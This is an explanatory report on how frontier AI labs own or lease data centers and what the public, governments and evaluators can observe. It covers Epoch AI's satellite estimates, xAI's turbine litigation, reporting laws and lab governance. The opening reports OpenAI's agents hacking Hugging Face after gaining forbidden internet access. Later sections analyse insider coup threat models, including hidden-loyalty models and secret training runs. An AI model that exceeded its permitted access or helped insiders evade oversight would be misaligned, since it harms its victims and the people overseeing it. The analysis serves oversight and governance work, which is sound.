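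| July 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face | They compared findings and connected the two incidents |

OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, and OpenAI connected the attack to them a week after it ended. An internal team had seen agents gain forbidden internet access as early as late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them.

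OpenAI doesn't credit any compute provider in its account of the detection or its list of key events. Some of the affected systems ran on a public cloud, whose owner OpenAI doesn't name. The agents also used an application that a customer hosted on Modal, a cloud platform. Modal confirmed that its own platform had not been compromised. OpenAI doesn't mention in its account that Modal noticed the activity.

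The outside investigation instead studied how the agents behaved. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. None of OpenAI's three alerts falls in that week.

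The cloud companies may have noticed nothing, or they may have warned OpenAI privately. The activity could also have looked like ordinary customer traffic to them, since OpenAI rents machines to run large numbers of agents. According to the public record, OpenAI's own monitoring and the victim of the attack detected the activity.

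## What can the public, governments and outside evaluators see?

The public can estimate a data center's size and power fairly well from outside the fence and can sometimes work out who uses it, but learns almost nothing about the computing jobs it runs. Governments learn somewhat more, mostly from reports the labs write themselves. Outside evaluators could see much more if the labs let them in.

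### From rooftop fans to chips and dollars

Much of what outsiders know about Abilene, Colossus and Lake Mariner comes from one public database, run by Epoch AI. It finds sites through news reports, company announcements, social media and sometimes luck. Its researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while mapping a nearby Meta campus. In another case, they knew only that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, so they searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings from an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana.

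In a satellite image, an AI data center differs from a warehouse in having rows of cooling units, a line of backup generators and a substation close by. The cooling units are the most useful for measurement. Chips worth billions of dollars would overheat without them, and according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) they are hard to hide. The estimate then proceeds in steps:

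1. Researchers count the cooling units and note features such as the number and diameter of the fans.
2. They estimate the capacity of each unit with a statistical model, which they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
3. IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead. The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies.
4. Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead). The two overheads account for the rest of the server and the network. For chips other than Nvidia's, Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74.
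5. Computing capacity = number of chips × peak speed of each chip, which Epoch AI converts into H100-equivalents.
6. Capital cost = IT power × $38 billion per gigawatt, of which $26 billion is for servers and network equipment and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works.

If the researchers don't know the chip type, they infer it from their estimates of which chips the company owned, assuming about three months between sale and installation.

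For the first Fluidstack building at Lake Mariner, the estimates of chip count, computing capacity and cost follow from the power estimate. Epoch AI puts the building at 42 MW and about 25,100 of Google's TPUs, or 1.67 kW per chip including its share of servers and network. Each TPU is equivalent to about 2.35 H100s, so the building has the equivalent of about 59,000 H100s. At $38 billion per gigawatt, 42 MW costs $1.6 billion.

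Epoch AI's cost figure is therefore just the power figure multiplied by a standard rate. For Colossus 1, 340 MW at that rate gives the reported $12.9 billion, even though xAI put its machines in an existing factory. Epoch AI acknowledges that prices for chips, labor and land also vary from site to site.

Permits provide a check on the images. Data centers usually need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often includes the number and size of the generators, the owner and the building plans. Generator capacity used to be a good guide to a site's peak demand, but it is becoming less reliable at the largest sites. At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW. For each building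 at Abilene, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the researchers settled on 147 MW.

### How accurate is the picture?

Epoch AI could compare only two of its estimates, including the one for Omaha, with a known cooling capacity, and both were almost exact. Where it had another reference value, such as a power estimate based on the number of chips, the cooling model gave between 77 and 118 percent of that value. The researchers had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so its errors at new sites are probably larger. They expect an IT power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time, so a site listed at 300 MW would usually have a true capacity between about 215 and 420 MW.

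The worst errors come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size, because its researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. This is a significant gap for anyone tracking Anthropic, because Amazon supplies much of its computing.

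When it launched in November 2025, the database had 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing. By September 16, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 44 percent, across 86 sites. The estimate for November 6 was 45 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. The missing sites are mostly those below about 100 MW and those abroad. The database includes all of the labs' flagship campuses, so outsiders can follow those better than the overall percentage suggests.

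Predictions are less reliable than measurements. At launch, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1 GW of total power in February 2026 and Abilene to reach it in July. Its later figures imply that Colossus 2 reached that level between April and June, and Abilene only around November 1.

Some of the "current" figures are forecasts. In August, Epoch AI projected that Lake Mariner's second Fluidstack building would start by October 31 and bring the running capacity to 210 MW. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, an automatic log of changes to the database, lists the same increase on that date. The building may have opened on schedule, but the log doesn't show whether anyone observed the opening or the date simply arrived. At Abilene, the estimate lagged instead. Epoch AI raised it from 421 MW to 618 MW of running capacity on October 28, seven weeks after Oracle had given investors the higher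 figure.

### What happened to the Lake Mariner entry

Epoch AI's July and August profiles of Lake Mariner give different sizes and owners. *Core42 Lake Mariner* (Epoch AI, 2026), the third entry in the table, explains most of the change.

| Entry | Owner | Users | IT power, running and planned | H100-equivalents, running and planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluidstack Lake Mariner, July 15 | Fluidstack | Anthropic, G42 | 100 MW; 436 MW | 130,000; 1,046,000 |
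| Anthropic Lake Mariner, August 24 | AI XPV Platform | Anthropic (likely) | 42 MW; 378 MW | 59,000; 527,000 |
| Core42 Lake Mariner, September 3 | Core42 | G42 (likely) | 58 MW; 58 MW | 72,000; 72,000 |

Epoch AI appears to have split the July entry in two. The two later entries add up to the same electrical power, both running and planned, and the same running computing power apart from rounding. Epoch AI also stopped listing Fluidstack, a tenant at the site, as the owner.

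Planned computing for the two entries together fell from 1,046,000 H100-equivalents to 599,000 because Epoch AI changed its assumption about the last two buildings, which have 168 MW each, and not because of the split. In July, Epoch AI expected 396,000 H100-equivalents in one and 520,000 in the other, probably because it assumed that later buildings would get newer chips. In August, it expected 234,000 in each, the same amount per megawatt as in the building already running. Two analysts who agree about all of a building's rooftop fans could therefore still differ by a factor of two about the computing inside.

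In June, Core42 announced that it had expanded at Lake Mariner from 18 MW to 60 MW, using Nvidia and AMD hardware, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's Core42 more than triples US data centre capacity to 60MW* (2026). Epoch AI's figure of 58 MW is close, but its entry lists only Nvidia chips. Epoch AI also counts the larger Core42 building as running from March 31, while noting that the fans were not moving in a drone video from May 8. Cooling equipment shows what a building could support, but moving fans are better evidence that it is in use.

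Outsiders have the most trouble identifying who uses a data center. Epoch AI labels some of its attributions speculative, including two from October 30. It named Meta as the user of a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and changed the chip owner at a site in Inner Mongolia from the company VNET to ByteDance.

### The turbines at Memphis and Southaven

Images taken by outsiders have had their biggest effect in a dispute over air pollution from xAI's gas turbines. The company disclosed little when it came to Memphis in June 2024. City council members told NPR (2024) that they learned of the project the night before the announcement or on the same day, although the mayor, the chamber of commerce and the utilities already knew. At the press conference, a speaker declined to give the location, citing "global security concerns".

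By spring 2025 xAI had installed 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1 without air permits. Memphis Mayor Paul Young said only 15 were on and the rest were in storage at the site, according to Outlook Business' *How Elon Musk's xAI Supercomputer Sparks Pollution Outrage in Memphis*. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group opposed to the turbines, had photographed the site from an airplane with a handheld thermal camera. The pictures showed 33 turbines giving off heat, and the Southern Environmental Law Center (2025) used them to rebut the officials' claim. xAI had applied to run only 15 turbines. The county approved those in July 2025, and xAI removed the other 20.

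The images contradicted the mayor's account, though there is no record that xAI itself gave a false number. Without the images, the public would have had only the official count.

The turbines for Colossus 2 are in Southaven. In July 2025, the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told the company that they needed no air permit because turbines on trailers were mobile and temporary. On January 15, 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restated its view that such turbines do need one. Almost two weeks later, a reporter from the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight flew a thermal drone over the site and recorded 15 unpermitted turbines running. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* also drew on public records showing that the company had used 18 of its 27 turbines since at least November. According to Floodlight's *Inside the reporting*, the idea for the drone flight came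 from the Memphis flight.

The state did not deny that the turbines were running, but said they were exempt. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, took this legal dispute to federal court on April 14, 2026. It wants the court to stop the unpermitted turbines, require better pollution controls and impose daily fines, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, is one of the NAACP's representatives in the case.

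The U.S. Department of Justice then asked to join the lawsuit as a plaintiff and have it dismissed, in *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*. Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reports that the department called the data center "a matter of paramount national security" and that Grok helped launch missiles during the conflict with Iran. On October 19, Judge Debra Brown let the government join but refused to let it dismiss the case. She found no plausible reading of the Clean Air Act that would allow the government to end a citizens' suit on its own, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

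Eleven days later, Brown rejected the company's own motion to dismiss. She ruled that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's rules and that the Clean Air Act's citizen-suit provision is constitutional, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. She has not decided whether the company must pay penalties or shut the turbines down. The state agency replied that it was not a party to the case and that the order did not bind it. On November 30 the federal government asked the court for permission to appeal the refusal to dismiss (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*).

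Meanwhile the number of turbines grew from 27 to 69. Mississippi let the company run some of them for five months beyond the usual 12-month limit because the permanent plant was late. The state issued a permit for 41 turbines in that plant in March 2026, and SpaceXAI says it will remove the temporary ones by July 2027, according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti*. Floodlight's images helped establish the facts in public, but ten months later the company was running a larger temporary plant than they showed. The judge may still order the company to stop running it.

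Regulators with legal authority over a site did not always know more about it than outsiders with photographs. Mississippi regulators learned at a meeting in July 2026 that SpaceXAI had started building on about 30 acres in Southaven without water-pollution permits, and inspectors visited the next day. Construction at one of the properties had apparently begun around the start of the year. Epoch AI uses free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites to detect this kind of land clearing, so anyone who checked could probably have seen it.

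A thermal camera can show that a turbine is running, and the turbine's rated output gives a rough estimate of how much power it supplies. The image can't show whether that power is used to train Grok, answer questions or run an insider's private project.

### Plans that cameras can't see

Images help only after visible work on a site begins. In Effingham County, Georgia, non-disclosure agreements hid OpenAI's plan for its campus while the site was still an empty industrial tract. County land records revealed the buyer and the price only after the sale. A lawsuit now challenges the sale, partly over that secrecy.

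OpenAI has since promised not to use such agreements and to publish an annual audit. It made these promises alongside its November 2026 commitments on power costs, construction plans and electricity use. Read literally, those commitments cover no operating site. An audit of them would show residents whether OpenAI had paid its share and kept to its plans. It would not cover which models were running or who was using them, and the promise does not give auditors access to the cluster software.

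The ban on secrecy agreements could help local people more than the audit, because it applies before a county approves a project. But it would not bind the developers at most Stargate sites, who could still ask officials to sign secrecy agreements.

### What investors learn

A company that sells shares to the public must tell investors about its large contracts, risks and legal troubles, so stock market filings have revealed things that permits and images could not. The prospectuses of SpaceX and Anthropic, for example, gave the price of the Colossus deal and the terms on which either company could leave it.

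Investors were also the first to hear about SpaceXAI's water-permit violations. On October 22, 2026, the company told them it might owe as much as $6.1 million, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. The state released the details about two weeks later. Mississippi would not confirm the amount. At the maximum penalty of $25,000 a day, $6.1 million would correspond to 244 days of violations, or about four months at each of two properties if the violations happened at the same time.

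Filings have large gaps because US rules let companies black out parts of a contract that they treat as confidential and consider immaterial to investors. CoreWeave's published agreement with OpenAI is partly blacked out, and SpaceX did not name the customer that provided a third of its revenue.

Anthropic's prospectus comes closer than any other filing to describing the work itself, because it breaks down the company's computing by use. Most of that computing goes to research and development, according to Tom's Hardware. This is useful to anyone worried about unreleased models, since it means that serving customers takes a smaller share. But the figure covers the whole company and many sites, so it would not reveal a small group's project. Securities regulators ask whether a company misled its investors, and misuse of a model would interest them mainly if it threatened the value of the shares.

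### What labs must report to governments

Several laws and proposals have aimed to give governments information about frontier AI development. They differ in which companies must provide it, and that determines whether the requirement still applies when a lab stops using a cloud provider.

| Rule | Status | Who reports | What the government learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023, on models | Revoked January 2025 | The developer | Training runs above 10²⁶ operations, security measures and safety test results |
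| The same order, on clusters | Revoked January 2025 | Whoever acquires, develops or possesses a large cluster | Its location and total computing power |
| US Commerce Department rule for cloud companies | Proposed January 2024 | The cloud company | Foreign customers' identities and some of their large training runs |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | The developer, with separate duties for cluster operators | Safety plans and incidents; operators would have had to check their largest customers |
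| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The developer | Serious safety incidents and summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | The developer | Safety incidents, within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, on general-purpose models | Duties began August 2025 | The developer | Training computation, energy use and serious incidents |

The cluster rule in the 2023 executive order came closest to collecting the information in Epoch AI's database. It applied to machines in one data center that were linked by fast networks and could together perform 10²⁰ operations per second. Epoch AI puts the first Fluidstack building at Lake Mariner at 1.16 × 10²⁰ in 8-bit arithmetic, so even that 42 MW site might have qualified, depending on which arithmetic the government used. The government would have learned officially what Epoch AI has to infer from cooling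 fans, but not which jobs the cluster was running.

The order also left open who should report when control is divided. At Lake Mariner, the chip owner, the operator and Anthropic might each "possess" the cluster. The answer would have been clear at a site like Colossus 2, where one company holds nearly every layer.

Two of the proposals depended on a cloud company separate from the AI lab. The Commerce Department's rule would have required cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trained a large model that could be used for cyberattacks. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI are American companies, so the rule would not have covered their accounts even when they rented all their computing power.

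California's SB 1047 would have required a company operating a large cluster to identify any customer renting enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, assess whether the customer intended to train one, and be able to shut down that customer's machines promptly. Oracle would have had these duties toward OpenAI at Abilene, and SpaceXAI would have had them toward Anthropic. A lab that ran its own cluster for its own models would have had no customer to check. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so these duties never became law, but the labs' move into their own sites has reduced what a future version of the same rule could achieve.

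SB 53, which California passed a year later, places no duty on cluster operators. It does require the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, wherever the machines are and whoever owns them. Because the labs do the assessing, a summary would reveal misuse by insiders only if the people writing it knew about the misuse and were willing to report it. Developers must also report certain incidents, but most of these involve deaths, injuries or a model escaping control, so quietly using a model for private ends would probably not count.

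California also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. This may be the most useful part of the law for detecting insiders, because a colleague with access to the job records could notice something that landlords, investors and people studying satellite images would miss. New York's law is similar but gives developers less time to report an incident.

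The EU AI Act applies stricter duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Their developers must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The Commission can also request access to a model and evaluate it. The main duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, so they might not cover a model that a lab keeps for its own research, which insiders can use but the public has never seen.

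None of these rules provides for routine checks of the jobs running on a cluster. Even under the strictest, the government would compare one company's statements with another's or rely on the lab's word.

### Evaluators inside the lab

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. Unlike every other kind of outside view, this one doesn't depend on who owns the building or the chips, so evaluators would keep it even if all three labs ran every machine themselves. An embedded evaluator could in principle look at the same records for a job at Abilene, in Amazon's cloud or at Colossus.

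Outside evaluators with a copy of a finished model can test what it can do, but they can't learn who else is using it. To notice a private project, they would need the cluster software's records, which connect jobs to people. They would also need to know what normal use looks like, because a lab starts many experiments every day.

Permanent access for evaluators also matters. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI chose the single week that visiting investigators from METR and Redwood Research studied. An evaluator with permanent access and a free choice of records could also have asked about the earlier warnings.

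Both promises are voluntary. An evaluator whom the lab's management can invite in or send away is well placed to catch a rogue employee whom management also wants to catch. But if the lab's leaders were behind the misuse, they would control the evaluator's access. A government could close part of that gap by requiring labs to keep evaluators in place and letting them report directly to a regulator.

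## Does the move make it easier for insiders to seize power?

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organization Forethought in April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a handful of people attempt a seizure of power that used to take thousands. People who seize power have usually needed many others to help them, or at least not to resist, and soldiers, officials and engineers can refuse. They argue that AI systems better than human experts at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design could replace much of that help.

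"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three routes. Political or military leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them. The leaders of an AI project could build systems with a hidden loyalty to themselves. Senior people in a lab or a government could keep the strongest models to themselves and use them to gain power step by step. Data centers matter most to the third route, because running many copies of a model takes a great deal of computing power.

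In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counted AI companies among the actors who might use AI to take power, partly because they control large data centers. He suggested that companies could promise not to let individuals use large amounts of computing without accountability.

### The argument in five premises

1. Seizing power normally takes the cooperation of many people, and their refusal is a check.
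2. Sufficiently capable AI could do the work of many of those people.
3. A few people inside a lab could have a stronger model than anyone else has.
4. They could get enough chips to run many copies of it.
5. Nobody able to stop them would find out and act in time.

If all five hold, a few insiders could gain power that human helpers would have denied them. People who reject the argument usually doubt that AI could replace so many helpers, but data center ownership doesn't affect that, or who has the strongest model. A lab with its own sites may end up with more chips, but insiders at a lab that rents already have access to plenty. OpenAI, for example, had 1.9 GW of rented capacity at the end of 2025.

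The move out of the hyperscalers' clouds therefore mainly affects the last premise. A cloud company is outside the group of insiders, so it might find out and act. To stop them, it would have to notice the activity, recognize it as misuse, have the right to intervene and be willing to use that right. If each step had a 50% chance and the steps were independent, the company would step in about one time in sixteen. These odds are only illustrative, and probably too high for recognizing misuse, but if the original protection was small, the move can't remove much.

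### Did hyperscalers ever check the labs?

One reply is that cloud companies never acted as a check on labs, so nothing is lost when a lab leaves. Heim and colleagues found limits on what cloud companies can see, which supports this reply, though they don't draw that conclusion. CoreWeave gave up the right to end OpenAI's contract over a breach of its usage policy. Microsoft would have lost a lot of money by cutting off OpenAI, since it owned a large stake in the company.

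The events of November 2023 are the best evidence for this reply. Whether or not the board was right to dismiss Altman, Microsoft used its position as the outside company with the most leverage over OpenAI to help him against it.

But a cloud company can be useful even if it doesn't recognize misuse while it is happening. Not knowing what it records or which of its engineers might ask questions may deter some insiders. It also keeps billing records that the insiders can't delete, and a board or court that became suspicious later could ask for them. Heim and colleagues wanted the law to require cloud companies to check what labs reported, which implies that they would count a lab's move to its own data centers as the loss of a possible check, even if the existing one was weak.

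### Would more suppliers be safer?

The labs now deal with more outside companies than they did when each relied on one or two clouds, which could make misuse harder. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi lists Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda, but doesn't argue that they make Anthropic safer, so that conclusion is only an inference. Lake Mariner alone involves a landlord, an operator, a chip owner and two guarantors. Each has employees who could notice something wrong, refuse an instruction or go to the police.

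How much this helps depends on whether the insiders need all the suppliers or just one. Suppose that each of five suppliers had a 10 percent chance of noticing a private project on its own machines. If the project had to use all five, the chance that at least one would notice is

1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ ≈ 41 percent

If the whole project fitted at one supplier, the chance of detection would be 10 percent, or less if the insiders picked the least attentive company. Abilene and Colossus 2 each have the equivalent of about a million H100s, so few projects would be too big for one site. Having more suppliers also makes oversight harder to organize, because a regulator would have to deal with more companies.

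### The hyperscalers' own power

The worry that a few people could control advanced AI also applies to the people who run Microsoft, Amazon and Google. In a January 2025 report, US Federal Trade Commission staff warned that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could make it costly for developers to switch providers and could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information. The staff were concerned with competition, so their report supports this argument only by implication. Microsoft's 2025 contract with OpenAI gave it rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, including models meant only for internal use. A cloud company that had such rights at several labs, as well as its own models, would hold a serious concentration of power.

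OpenAI and Anthropic benefit from having more than one supplier, since no single cloud company can now halt all their work. Amazon and Google also have little formal power inside Anthropic. Their class of Anthropic stock has no votes except where the law requires them, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

SpaceXAI's independence has not spread power in the same way. Musk controls the lab, its data centers, its gas turbines and the Starlink satellite network. Other labs and Google rent from him.

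### Is a dedicated site harder to steal from?

Labs can also argue for their own sites on security grounds. In 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, advised labs on how to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They recommended keeping all copies on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access. They did not advise leaving the cloud, but a site built for one lab could make both steps easier, because it has no other tenants and the lab can design the security in from the start.

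Model theft matters to the insider argument too, because a thief who copied a model could misuse it without working at the lab. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want strong security at AI projects. But measures against theft don't necessarily stop people who are allowed to use the model from misusing it. Giving fewer people access also leaves fewer potential witnesses. A leased site may add people from outside the lab. At Lake Mariner, Anthropic apparently relies on Fluidstack's staff, and there is no public comparison of Fluidstack's security with Amazon's.

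### Who can direct the computing inside each company?

If outside companies rarely check insiders, more depends on the labs' own rules. Voting control determines who can dismiss the people with logins to a cluster, though it doesn't itself give anyone a login.

| | SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides ordinary shareholder votes | Musk | The seven co-founders, as a group | Not set out in a prospectus |
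| Who chooses most of the board | Musk | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The OpenAI Foundation |
| Who can dismiss the chief executive | Holders of Class B shares, meaning Musk | The board | The board |
| Main evidence | Prospectus, 2026 | Prospectus, 2026 | Statements by OpenAI and state officials, 2025 |

Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), each Class A share, the kind sold to the public, has one vote and each Class B share has ten. Class B holders also elect a majority of the directors. Musk held 12.3 percent of the common stock and 93.6 percent of Class B, which gave him 85.1 percent of the votes before the listing, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk to Seize Total Control of SpaceX IPO*. Fortune (2026), reporting on a protest letter from fund overseers, gives a lower figure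 of 79 percent. SpaceX left the percentage blank in its June 1 draft, but either figure is well over half the votes.

Only Class B holders can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, so his removal would require his own vote. The board includes the finance chief, Bret Johnsen, who works under Musk, and Antonio Gracias, whose firm apparently leases computing hardware to SpaceX. It also includes Donald Harrison, an executive at Google, which is a competitor and a customer. Directors have legal duties to the company, but these directors supervise Musk and owe their seats to him. Shareholders who suspected misuse of the company's chips would have trouble suing in open court, since SpaceX's terms push disputes into arbitration and limit where shareholders can bring claims, as Wang reported for Reuters.

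Lichtenberg notes that unequal voting is common, and that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's version is unusual because it divides control between two bodies. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the general vote, held by a company that the seven co-founders own. Issuing more stock can't dilute that 50.1 percent. The founders also keep ordinary shares with about 1.6 percent of the votes each, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO: Shares of founders and insiders before and after the offering*. With the Class F share, this would give them about 61 percent in total.

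Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use this share, so four of the seven can decide. If there is no majority, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share has no expiry date, but it disappears if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days. It was added after Anthropic's first confidential draft, which gave control to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Anthropic (2026) priced its shares on November 18 and expected to complete the sale two days later. It planned to issue the founders' share just before completion, so the share should now exist.

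The trust elects and can remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company and no authority over its daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They can't dismiss the chief executive, but they can replace directors until the board is willing to do so. On thezvi's reading, the founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust. Employees vote on a limited set of matters, and their voting power depends mostly on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

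According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The company's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the committee that handles board nominations, which stock exchange rules would normally reserve for independent directors. The board could dismiss Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, but he is one of the seven founders who vote the Class F share and so control the ordinary shareholder vote.

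OpenAI has no public prospectus to compare with these, and it doesn't plan to go public until next year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. When it restructured in October 2025, OpenAI said its nonprofit foundation would appoint the company's directors and could remove them. Delaware's attorney general also described a foundation committee that could halt a model's release on safety grounds. But nearly the same people sat on both boards at the time, which weakens the foundation as a separate check. The power to halt a release may also do little against insiders, who would not want to release the model.

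### Three situations

The table applies the argument to an ordinary shared cloud, Abilene, SpaceXAI's own share of Colossus, and Lake Mariner, which represents the sites Anthropic leases.

| Site | Secret training run | Private use of existing models | Leaders defy a board or court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cloud | Lab staff would probably notice; the cloud company might. Either could stop it | Lab staff might notice and could stop it | The cloud company could cut off access under a court order |
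| Abilene | OpenAI staff would probably notice; Oracle would see a large run but expect one. Either could stop it | OpenAI staff might notice and could stop it | Oracle could cut off access under a court order |
| Colossus | SpaceXAI staff would probably notice and could stop it | SpaceXAI staff might notice and could stop it | SpaceXAI staff would have to obey the order themselves; the utility could cut part of the power |
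| Lake Mariner | Anthropic staff would probably notice; Fluidstack might. Either could stop it | Anthropic staff might notice and could stop it | Fluidstack could cut off access under a court order |

"Could stop it" means physically able to stop it. A cloud company or operator that acted alone might break its contract, and an employee who did so might lose their job.

#### A secret training run

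A few insiders could hide an unapproved training run from the rest of their lab much more easily at a large site than at a small one. If chips average 35 percent of their peak speed, the complete Abilene campus would need about three days for a run of 10²⁶ operations, and a tenth of the campus would need about a month. Colossus 2 would take about as long as Abilene. The single building running for Anthropic at Lake Mariner would need all its chips for eight weeks. Frontier training runs are probably larger than this now, but adding a hidden loyalty to an existing model could take far less computation.

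Colleagues waiting for the same chips, or the staff who schedule jobs, would probably be the first to notice an unapproved run. A cloud company would have trouble recognizing one because it has no list of the runs the lab has approved. The lab's board could help by giving the operator a list directly, so that it didn't come from the managers being checked. That would work at Abilene or Lake Mariner, where another company runs the machines, but not at Colossus.

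The arrangements also differ in who would hold the evidence after a secret run. Oracle would still have records of how much computing OpenAI had used at Abilene, while the detailed records at Colossus would belong to the company whose leaders might be under investigation.

#### Computing diverted to a private purpose

Insiders who only ran an existing model would be harder to catch than insiders who trained a new one, because their work would look like ordinary inference. Moving from a hyperscaler to Oracle, Fluidstack or a self-run site changes little here, because the hyperscaler could hardly detect this use either.

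A shortage of computing may protect against insiders' private projects better than any supplier could. Anthropic says it doesn't have enough computing to meet demand for its products, so a large private project there would take chips from paying customers or other researchers, and somebody would probably complain. SpaceX told investors that it had enough computing for its own models and its customers, so staff at SpaceXAI might have less reason to ask about missing chips.

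A private purpose would also be harder to define at SpaceXAI. Musk runs several companies, and SpaceX could legitimately sell computing to one of them under a proper contract. A director would have to decide whether a use served SpaceX or only Musk, and would probably depend on Musk's managers for the facts. At Anthropic and OpenAI, directors with other backers could ask the same question with less to lose, if an employee or an embedded evaluator alerted them to a questionable use.

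#### Leaders who defy their board or a court

Outside companies matter most in an open dispute, because nobody has to detect it. Suppose a board dismissed a chief executive who refused to leave and still had loyal engineers. The company running the machines would have to decide whose instructions to follow. Its lawyers would probably tell it to obey the board, but a supplier can also help the other side, as Microsoft did in 2023.

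This situation is very unlikely at SpaceX, because Musk chooses most of the directors and only he can remove himself. At Anthropic, the trust could replace the directors, and the new majority could dismiss the chief executive and tell Fluidstack to lock him out. If the founders disputed the trust's authority, two groups would claim to speak for Fluidstack's customer, and Fluidstack would probably wait for a judge to decide.

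A court order is easier to carry out when an independent company runs the machines. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave expressly allows CoreWeave to suspend service when an injunction requires it. For Anthropic, a judge might have to send orders to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceXAI and Fluidstack, because the lab could move work between them. That would take more paperwork, but none of those companies would be the defendant.

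At Colossus, the judge would have to address the order to SpaceXAI. Its employees could obey even if its leaders did not, and the Tennessee Valley Authority could be ordered to cut the grid supply. But the turbines in Southaven belong to the company or run on its behalf, so officials might have to enter the site to stop them. Emergency orders can come within days, but ordinary cases move slowly. The NAACP sued over the turbines in April 2026, and by the end of November the judge in that case had not ruled on whether to shut them down.
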